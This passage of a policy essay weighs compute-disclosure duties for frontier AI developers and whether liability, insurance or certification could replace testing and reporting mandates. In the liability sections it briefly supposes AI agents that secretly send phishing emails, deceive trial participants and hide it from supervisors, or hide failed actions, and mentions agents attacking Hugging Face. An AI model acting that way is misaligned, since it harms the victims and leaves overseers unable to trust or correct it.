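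| EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk | That a model has passed 10^25 or will do so; the compute figure on request |
| California, New York and Illinois | Helps decide who is covered | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Helps decide who is covered | Larger developers register, but without a compute figure |

The American order went furthest, requiring developers to keep the federal government informed about their training plans, safety tests and protection of model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 of the holdout's chips, had to report their location and computing power. The Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports but hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

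The EU's disclosure duty is the main one still in force. Its two-week deadline can start when a developer learns that a model will pass the computing threshold, so the notice will often be due before training ends.

Under the state laws, each developer determines for itself whether it is covered. Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies may decide they aren't, and cite experience with a New York City law that requires employers who use certain hiring software to publish an audit of it. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software, but outsiders couldn't tell.

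### A figure that harms nobody

Using computing power doesn't in itself harm anyone. A company that spent 10^26 operations forecasting the weather would endanger nobody. Training a frontier model may well be dangerous, but failing to disclose how much computing power it took doesn't add to the danger. If two companies train identical models with identical safeguards and only one tells the government, their models are equally safe.

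Compute disclosure is the hardest of the three duties to justify as a way to prevent harm. An incident report can warn another developer, and a safety test can reveal a flaw, but a compute figure only helps officials decide which developers to investigate. Even if the state may compel people to help prevent harm they don't cause, disclosing the figure prevents harm only if officials investigate and find something they can act on.

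One defence is that officials need the figure to enforce the other duties. In the earlier example of a model with a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw, an outside test was worth $8 million more than it cost. If a notice costs $10,000 to prepare, the duty pays for itself as long as at least one notice in 800 leads testers to a similar model they would otherwise have missed.

The holdout could answer that everyone already knows who the frontier developers are. That is mostly true for models on sale, but less so for newcomers and for models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. The defence of disclosure works for these cases, but it depends entirely on the other duties. If no law lets anyone test a model before release, advance notice of a training run does little good. And if officials only want to know who has to report incidents, the holdout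 could confirm that it is above the threshold without disclosing the exact figure.

### Registering a hazardous site

Compute disclosure also resembles the registration of hazardous sites. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress passed a law requiring companies that store more than a set amount of a hazardous chemical to file a yearly inventory with state and local officials and the fire department. Companies must file even if they have never had a leak, because firefighters need to know what a building contains before a fire starts.

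The comparison supports the idea that a careful company may have to identify itself. But a tank of chlorine is dangerous whatever its owner plans to do with it, while a model trained with 10^26 operations may be harmless. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) compares the supply of AI chips to uranium enrichment because compute is easy to count and detect and comes from a few suppliers. These are good reasons to think governments could monitor compute, but they don't show that a large amount of it is dangerous.

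A closer comparison may be the reports that American banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000. Most of these transactions are innocent, and the reports are useful only because they show investigators where to look. The Supreme Court upheld reporting rules of this kind in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Banks file about 20 million such reports a year, far more than anyone can follow up. AI developers carry out only a few dozen large training runs a year, so officials could read every notice.

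The remaining defence is that disclosure has only minor drawbacks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes between rules that restrict what developers may do with a model and rules that only require them to register it. It argues that the benefits of restrictions must be carefully weighed against their drawbacks, whereas registration lets the government see much more of the industry and has practically no downside.

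The state still needs a reason to compel disclosure, though, even when complying is easy. It couldn't require people to report what they had for breakfast just because it would take ten seconds. But if a form takes only an afternoon, a fairly modest reason can overcome the presumption of liberty. A reasonable chance of finding a dangerous model in time seems enough, provided that compute is some guide to which models are dangerous.

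### How well compute indicates danger

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so the EU's threshold falls between the two models. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better than the largest Llama 3.1 on most measures, though its training used less than a tenth of the compute.

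Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Epoch gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so this tenfold drop could take anywhere from about a year and a half to four years.

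Small models also catch up with older large ones. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on a widely used test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction. Training compute fell less, by a factor of 34. The 2022 model, Google's PaLM, was trained on 780 billion tokens and the 2024 model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, on 3.3 trillion, so the formula gives 2.5 × 10^24 and 7.5 × 10^22 operations. The test doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but if those follow a similar path, a fixed threshold will miss more of them each year.

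A developer can also make a model more capable after its initial training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for initial training. For the holdout's model, that would be less than 1.2 × 10^24 operations. So even if the law counts fine-tuning, a change that makes a model much better at hacking may hardly affect the reported total.

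The total excludes compute used while people are using a model. A model can work on a problem for longer, or try it many times and keep the best answer. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers immediately, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can use more compute to answer. The paper compares the EU's law, the rescinded American order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none covers this kind of compute.

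The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that giving models more computing power when they run could defeat regulation based on training compute. But in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) he also points out that many current methods of using this extra power stop helping after a while. Someone who gave a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, 100,000 times the usual computing power might not be able to use most of it well. A small model given a lot of computing power therefore won't always match a big one.

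A government could also ask developers how much compute they use to run their models. A yearly total would reveal little about any customer, but it would also be a poor measure of danger, because a popular recipe assistant could use more compute than a hacking tool. Officials would learn more from seeing individual requests, but Ansari notes that this kind of monitoring directly affects users' privacy. Disclosing training compute, by contrast, reveals nothing about what users asked a model to do.

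Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute may work best as an inexpensive first filter and that laws shouldn't rely on it alone. That seems right. If the filter picks out a harmless model, its developer has filled in an unnecessary form, which is a much smaller mistake than banning the model. Test results would be a better guide to danger, but they come later, when the company's staff may already be using the model.

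The filter's more serious mistake is missing a dangerous small model. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold helps, because the Commission can consider test results, dataset size and the number of users, including whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

### What a rival could learn

A developer that refuses to disclose its compute figure might object that the figure is a trade secret. But the figure alone does not reveal the model's size or the amount of training data. A total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could come from 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens, or from twice as many parameters and half as many tokens, and a rival would need to know which.

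A second disclosure can fill that gap. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish summaries of their training data, including the number of data points. If a developer published its exact number of tokens as well as its compute, anyone could estimate the model's parameter count. AB 2013 reduces this risk by allowing general ranges. With a range of 10 to 30 trillion tokens, the same compute total would be consistent with anything from about 670 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

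American courts have treated trade secrets as property, so the government may have to pay for disclosing them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for revealing data it had promised to keep confidential. The government owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

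The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Oregon, was less protective in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). It upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report costs, revenues and prices for certain drugs, and lets the state publish even trade secrets if that is in the public interest. The court held that a drug company has no investment-backed expectation that its trade secrets will stay secret, according to PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, which petitioned the Supreme Court against the ruling. But the association was challenging the law in general, and Oregon hadn't disclosed any trade secrets, according to inversecondemnation, a blog on property law, so a company whose secret a state had published might have a better chance.

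None of these cases gives the holdout much help against a confidential notice. Officials would learn its compute figure, but its rivals wouldn't, so the secret would keep its value. A hacker who stole the notice might still learn roughly how large the next model is and when it will be ready, which would interest a competitor but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The computing cluster's location is more sensitive because it could help a saboteur, so officials should ask for it only if they need it.

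### Whether a compute figure is speech

The other legal objection from a developer that refuses to take part is that the government would be forcing it to speak. The US First Amendment protects companies as well as people, and it can bar the government from compelling speech as well as from censoring it.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that judges use. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For commercial speech, *Central Hudson* (1980) requires that a law directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements that are reasonably related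 to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, brought the leading AI case when it sued California over AB 2013. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the law probably regulates commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help people choose between models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He wanted more evidence about whether the summaries are much use to consumers.

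The Ninth Circuit's judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the appeal hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not published a decision by 28 November. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* (Transformer) explains that if the judges unexpectedly applied strict scrutiny, the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois could also be in danger.

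A climate case decided nine days before the hearing may be more relevant to compute. In a preliminary ruling described in National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the state probably can't require them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or the financial risks that climate change poses to their business. A company's own emissions are facts about its operations, while the risk report requires subjective judgements about the future on a politically contested issue.

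Disclosing training compute is much like reporting a company's own emissions, whereas assessing whether a model might cause a catastrophe is more like writing the climate risk report. Compute disclosure may therefore be the easiest of the three duties to defend in an American court, even though it is the hardest to justify by pointing to harm. To keep it defensible, a legislature should ask only for the figure, because a developer forced to publish a statement that its model carries "systemic risk" could argue that the law makes it take sides in a dispute.

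The speech objection seems weak as a matter of philosophy, leaving the law aside. Forcing people to profess beliefs they don't hold is a serious wrong, but a company that reports using 1.2 × 10^26 operations is only disclosing a fact. It can still add that compute is a poor measure of danger, a criticism that has some merit.

### Confidential filing or publication

Answering one of the two legal objections makes the other harder to answer. Confidential filing protects trade secrets, but it doesn't inform consumers or investors, which was the purpose California cited in defending its laws on training data and emissions. *Stolfi* suggests that a confidential filing requirement could still survive, because by PhRMA's account the Ninth Circuit applied the intermediate test to government reporting requirements for product-specific information in general. A legislature that wanted confidential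 notices should still state its actual reason, which is to find models that need testing, and be ready to show that officials use the notices to do so.

Publishing the figures would let journalists, academics and former employees compare them with what they know about a company's data centres, and they might catch a false figure. If only an understaffed office sees the figures, a developer could understate them for years. But publishing plans for a training run would reveal the holdout's intentions to rivals, and a rival that learned of a very large run might hurry its own.

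It therefore seems best to treat planned and finished runs differently. Before a run, a developer would confidentially tell the authority when it expected to finish and roughly how large the run would be, such as between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. Testers need the date more than an exact size, so that they can be ready. After release, the authority could publish the model's name and the same rough range. Outsiders could then check the range, and rivals would learn little they couldn't already estimate. The developer could keep the exact figure private unless officials had reason to doubt the range.

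## Whether liability, insurance or opt-in schemes would do instead

A developer can fairly object to compulsory testing, reporting or disclosure if a cheaper, milder arrangement would protect people just as well. The objection rests on a necessity test, under which the state may compel someone only if no milder measure would serve the purpose about as well. The European Court of Justice applies a version of this test in EU law. In *Fedesa* (1990) it held that authorities must choose the least onerous of several appropriate measures.

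The test should also count how a milder measure affects everyone else. A city can stop a factory's noise at night by closing the factory or, more mildly, by making it build thicker walls. Telling the neighbours to buy earplugs would be even easier on the factory, but only because the neighbours would bear the burden instead.

Voluntary pledges are not an adequate substitute for compulsion because they don't bind a developer that refuses to join. Lawsuits, insurance and certification are more serious alternatives, since each could give that developer a financial reason to protect third parties.

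### How damages make a developer count other people's losses

Tort law lets people sue over wrongful injuries that aren't breaches of contract, such as those from a car crash. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants it to be the main way of governing AI. He told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the price of an AI product leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy it. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm to strangers. A developer that cares only about profit won't install it unless it has to pay for the harm, in which case the safeguard saves it $3 million.

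Under the ordinary rule of negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that this rule is too narrow. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. He expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. He prefers strict liability, which makes the company pay however careful it was and so rewards it for finding precautions nobody has thought of yet.

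Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill along these lines. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities. Under the bill, the victims would no longer have to prove that a specific precaution would have prevented the harm. The developer would have to pay if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

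Liability would answer the careful holdout's main complaint about testing. In the earlier example, its model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing 30,000 people, and outside tests cost $10 million. At $10 million per death, its expected damages would be $300,000, far less than the cost of the tests. It would also keep its records private unless someone sued. But if the disaster happened, the damages would be $300 billion.

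### A $10 billion company and a $100 billion harm

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100 million.

A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the company only $50 million. If the precaution cost $200 million, a company that cared only about money would refuse it, even if a court were certain to award full damages. Another precaution might reduce the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion without changing the risk. The company would have no financial reason to pay for it, since either amount would bankrupt the company.

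Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. The problem matters a great deal for AI because, according to Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Courts can make the problem worse, since judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they think an enormous award would be unfair, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

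### Harms that never reach a court

A victim also has to show who caused the injury. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Suppose victims can trace only one harm in four. A company that causes $40 million of harm then pays $10 million, and it will take about as much care as if the other $30 million didn't exist.

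Courts cannot hold a developer liable when its part in causing a harm is too indirect. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for the result. It is also hard to sue over damage to elections, because no particular voter can prove a loss.

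Money can't compensate the dead, and Weil told Filan that American tort law doesn't count what a victim's life was worth to the victim. A large enough disaster might leave no working courts. Even in ordinary cases, a final judgment can take years, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

### Damages for what nearly happened

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but didn't cause. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and each person suffers $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. If a jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. This would be divided among the victims as punitive damages, giving each another $20 million.

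A punitive award of $2 billion would correct the incentive of a company worth $10 billion, because the company could pay that amount but not damages of $1 trillion. However, the award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple will be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the recklessness rule.

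Juries would have to estimate the 0.2 per cent, and experts might put it ten times lower or higher. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses, and before anything has gone wrong. He thinks juries needn't be precise as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

A more serious difficulty is that the scheme depends on small accidents coming before large ones. If only one risky system in ten caused a small accident first, the award in that case would have to be $20 billion to cover the other nine, which the company couldn't pay either. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a supporter of the idea concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. For example, a developer might avoid lawsuits by blocking its agents from the networks of hospitals and banks, without fixing whatever makes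 the agents deceive people.

### Insurance as a private licence

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he combined this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages. An insurer is likely to be more cautious than a company racing to release a model, and it charges for risk before anyone gets hurt.

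Suppose a developer that refuses outside testing needs a $10 billion insurance policy. If the insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay the full amount, a fair premium is $100 million. If outside tests convince the insurer that the chance is 0.1 per cent, the premium falls to $10 million. The developer can still refuse the tests, but that costs it $90 million a year. A company that values its secrecy enough might pay this, whereas a testing mandate would give it no choice.

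In this respect compulsory insurance is milder than compulsory testing. But under Weil's proposal, a developer must either find an insurer or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself before it can deploy its model. If the developer can't raise the capital, the insurer has much the same power over it as an official who licenses drugs, and needn't give reasons or hear an appeal. Insurers do have an incentive to offer cover, since they earn premiums only on the policies they sell. Still, the holdout could reasonably prefer a test with a deadline to compulsory insurance.

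Insurance also has limits. Weil's understanding in April 2024 was that policies tended to be capped at about $10 billion. With that much cover, the company in the example could pay $20 billion instead of $10 billion, and the victims would bear the remaining $80 billion. Insurers may also refuse to cover such uncertain and unprecedented risks. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by the 1980s uncertainty about lawsuits had caused a panic in the American insurance market, and some makers of vaccines and aircraft couldn't get cover.

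### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should jointly pay the rest. Friedman models this on state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from figures such as its compute and its AI revenue.

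Suppose five developers are worth $10 billion each, and one of them causes the $100 billion harm. It pays $10 billion, and the other four owe the remaining $90 billion but have only $40 billion between them. Victims are still $50 billion short, but the developers' incentives change considerably.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can pay | What halving the 1 per cent risk is worth to them each year |
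|---|---|---|
| The company alone | $10 billion | $50 million |
| The company and an insurer | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Five developers together | $50 billion | $250 million |
| Everyone, including the victims | $100 billion | $500 million |

The company refused the $200 million precaution when it bore the loss alone, but the precaution is now worth buying for the group. The other four gain $200 million from it, so they could contribute $150 million and still be $50 million better off. They would also want to know whether the money had made any difference. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done.

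But liability gives no company a right to see a rival's records. The four companies could ask the holdout for its incident log, but it could refuse, and they would still be liable for its disasters. Companies that exchange such information directly may also break antitrust law, as Ball points out, so they would need an intermediary. A mutual insurer could fill that role and expel members that refused inspection, but the threat of expulsion would do little to deter them unless the law required insurance.

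Shared liability leaves each company free to choose its own precautions but is hardly milder than a reporting duty. If each of the holdout's four rivals has a 1 per cent chance of such a disaster each year, the holdout has roughly a 4 per cent annual chance of losing everything. That is an expected cost of about $400 million a year, compared with only $3 million for joining the whole shared scheme in the earlier example.

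The holdout would also be paying for harm that somebody else caused, which is hard to justify on the harm-causation reading of Mill. If its share were based on compute and revenue, being careful wouldn't reduce that share much. Calculating the shares would require every developer's compute figure, so shared liability would depend on compute disclosure anyway.

### Certification in exchange for protection

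Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposed in 2025 that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer that chose to join one would be audited every year and, if it met the standards, protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a private body's licence, every company certified by that body would lose its protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

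Ball thinks tort law is a poor way to deal with misuse of AI because AI will be as basic as electricity. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything buyers then do with that intelligence. He also cites estimates that only about half the money paid in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 per cent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

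For the developer, this opt-in scheme easily passes the necessity test, since nobody has to join. But protecting the developer from lawsuits comes at other people's expense. If a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital, the hospital can sue only the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find. Even Nozick, who would allow some risky acts without the victims' consent, wanted the victims compensated. Certification might prevent enough attacks to make hospitals better off on average, but it wouldn't compensate a hospital that was attacked anyway.

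The offer also appeals least to the careful holdout. A developer that expects misuse claims to cost it only $1 million a year won't spend $3 million on joining. Others may decline if courts seem unlikely to hold them responsible for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies with this liability protection have less reason to exceed the official standard.

California considered giving developers legal protection in exchange for certification, then dropped most of the idea. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that gave developers civil immunity for harms from certified models. A later version created only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 provides neither. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit under one of the law's standards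 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

SB 813 has the state approve "independent verification organizations", which may take payment from the companies they assess as long as it doesn't depend on the result. It doesn't require any developer to hire one. The software trade group BSA credits amendments of 24 August with making this clear and with removing a proposed state commission. A companion law will make auditors register. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the laws' sponsors said they wanted to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own products. The laws make it easier to find an outside assessor, but a developer that holds out can still ignore them all.

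Newsom seems to have wanted more. Nine days later he ordered officials to recommend by 16 November whether verifiers should work inside frontier companies and whether incident reporting should cover every loss of control, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### When an offer amounts to pressure

A stronger opt-in scheme might attract everyone, but then a developer could complain that it had no real choice. Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion* compares a proposal with what would normally happen, or what people are morally expected to do. The proposal is a threat rather than an offer if refusing it would leave someone worse off than that baseline. A swimmer who tells a drowning man "I'll save you for $10,000" is making a threat, because the swimmer ought to save him anyway.

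An offer isn't coercive merely because it is generous. If a developer rightly owes $50 million a year in misuse claims and the state offers to cancel them in return for an audit, the developer can refuse and be no worse off than before. But if legislators first made developers liable for $500 million of harm they couldn't have prevented, and then excused those that accepted audits, the liability would be a fine for refusing an audit.

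Any scheme that sells developers protection from lawsuits faces a dilemma, because the state is either giving away money that belongs to victims, if the liability was fair, or threatening developers with something it had no right to impose, if it was unfair. The best response uses Ball's point about waste. If $100 million in damages delivers only $50 million to victims, the state could charge certified developers $60 million, pay it all to victims through a compensation fund, and leave both groups better off.

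An offer can also be too large to refuse. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress couldn't threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money unless the state expanded the programme, because more than 10 per cent of a state's budget was at stake. Chief Justice Roberts called it "a gun to the head". In 1987 the court had let Congress withhold highway money worth less than half a per cent of South Dakota's budget.

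Those cases concerned states, which have constitutional protections that companies lack. But a developer that refuses to join could be in a similar position if banks and hospitals refused to deal with uncertified developers. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard can't create liability by itself, but courts generally treat ignoring an industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. A developer could therefore find it hard to refuse an audit that all its rivals undergo.

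Pressuring a company to join in this way is less troubling than pressuring a person, and it may well be justified. But if the pressure is too strong for any developer to resist, the state needs much the same justification as it would for a mandate. An unwilling developer that can resist it will stay out, and other developers won't learn from its near misses.

### The case that mandates are unnecessary

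The best argument for doing without mandates relies on combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. An insurer that covered all five frontier developers would want to see each one's test results and incident log before setting a price. If it learned from the holdout's log that a common training method leads models to hide failed actions, it would have good reason to warn the other four, because it would pay for their accidents. California's Office of Emergency Services has no money at stake, and state law doesn't require it to warn anyone in the industry.

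Under liability, officials would also not have to decide which tests are good. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree that whoever causes harm should pay for it. A developer whose models were safe would pay little, and one that knew a better precaution than the official one could use it.

Insurance has improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured and became expert in making them safer. But it could learn which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often.

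### The case that the alternatives need mandates

Frontier AI has had few serious accidents, so an insurer would have to rely on developers' own records of near misses, which it can demand as a condition of cover. But the law would first have to make a developer that refuses to join buy insurance, so that developer would still be compelled to hand over its records, though to an insurer instead of a public office.

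Lawsuits depend even more on information that developers hold. Kierans and colleagues argue that secrecy at AI companies makes it hard to establish liability. If OpenAI had kept quiet about its agents' attack, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. A court can order a company to hand over documents only if they exist and a victim has already identified the right company.

Like a reporting duty, the fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from looking for risks or writing them down. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, requiring companies to investigate and document risks, which is itself a mandate. They conclude that liability should complement regulation and can't replace it. Weil disagrees about which should come first, but he accepts some direct regulation, provided it doesn't displace lawsuits.

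Incident reporting is difficult to replace because a near miss injures nobody, so nobody can sue over it. Ordinary liability also gives the holdout no reason to warn a rival, since the rival would pay for its own accident. Shared liability would give the holdout a reason, but only for disasters too large for the rival to pay for itself. If a warning cut the rival's yearly risk of such a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the holdout would save about $10 million. A short confidential report would do more and cost the holdout far less, so the duty to report passes the necessity test. Compute disclosure also passes, as long as officials use the figures, because it is hard to think of a milder measure that would reveal an unknown training run.

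Liability and insurance come closer to replacing mandatory testing than to replacing incident reporting or compute disclosure. For harms that a company and its insurer can pay in full, the insurer has good reason to insist on competent outside tests, and the state could accept those tests in place of its own after checking the method. In a $100 billion disaster, the company and its insurer would together bear only $20 billion, so they would buy too little testing. A testing mandate is therefore easiest to defend if it concentrates on dangers of that size.
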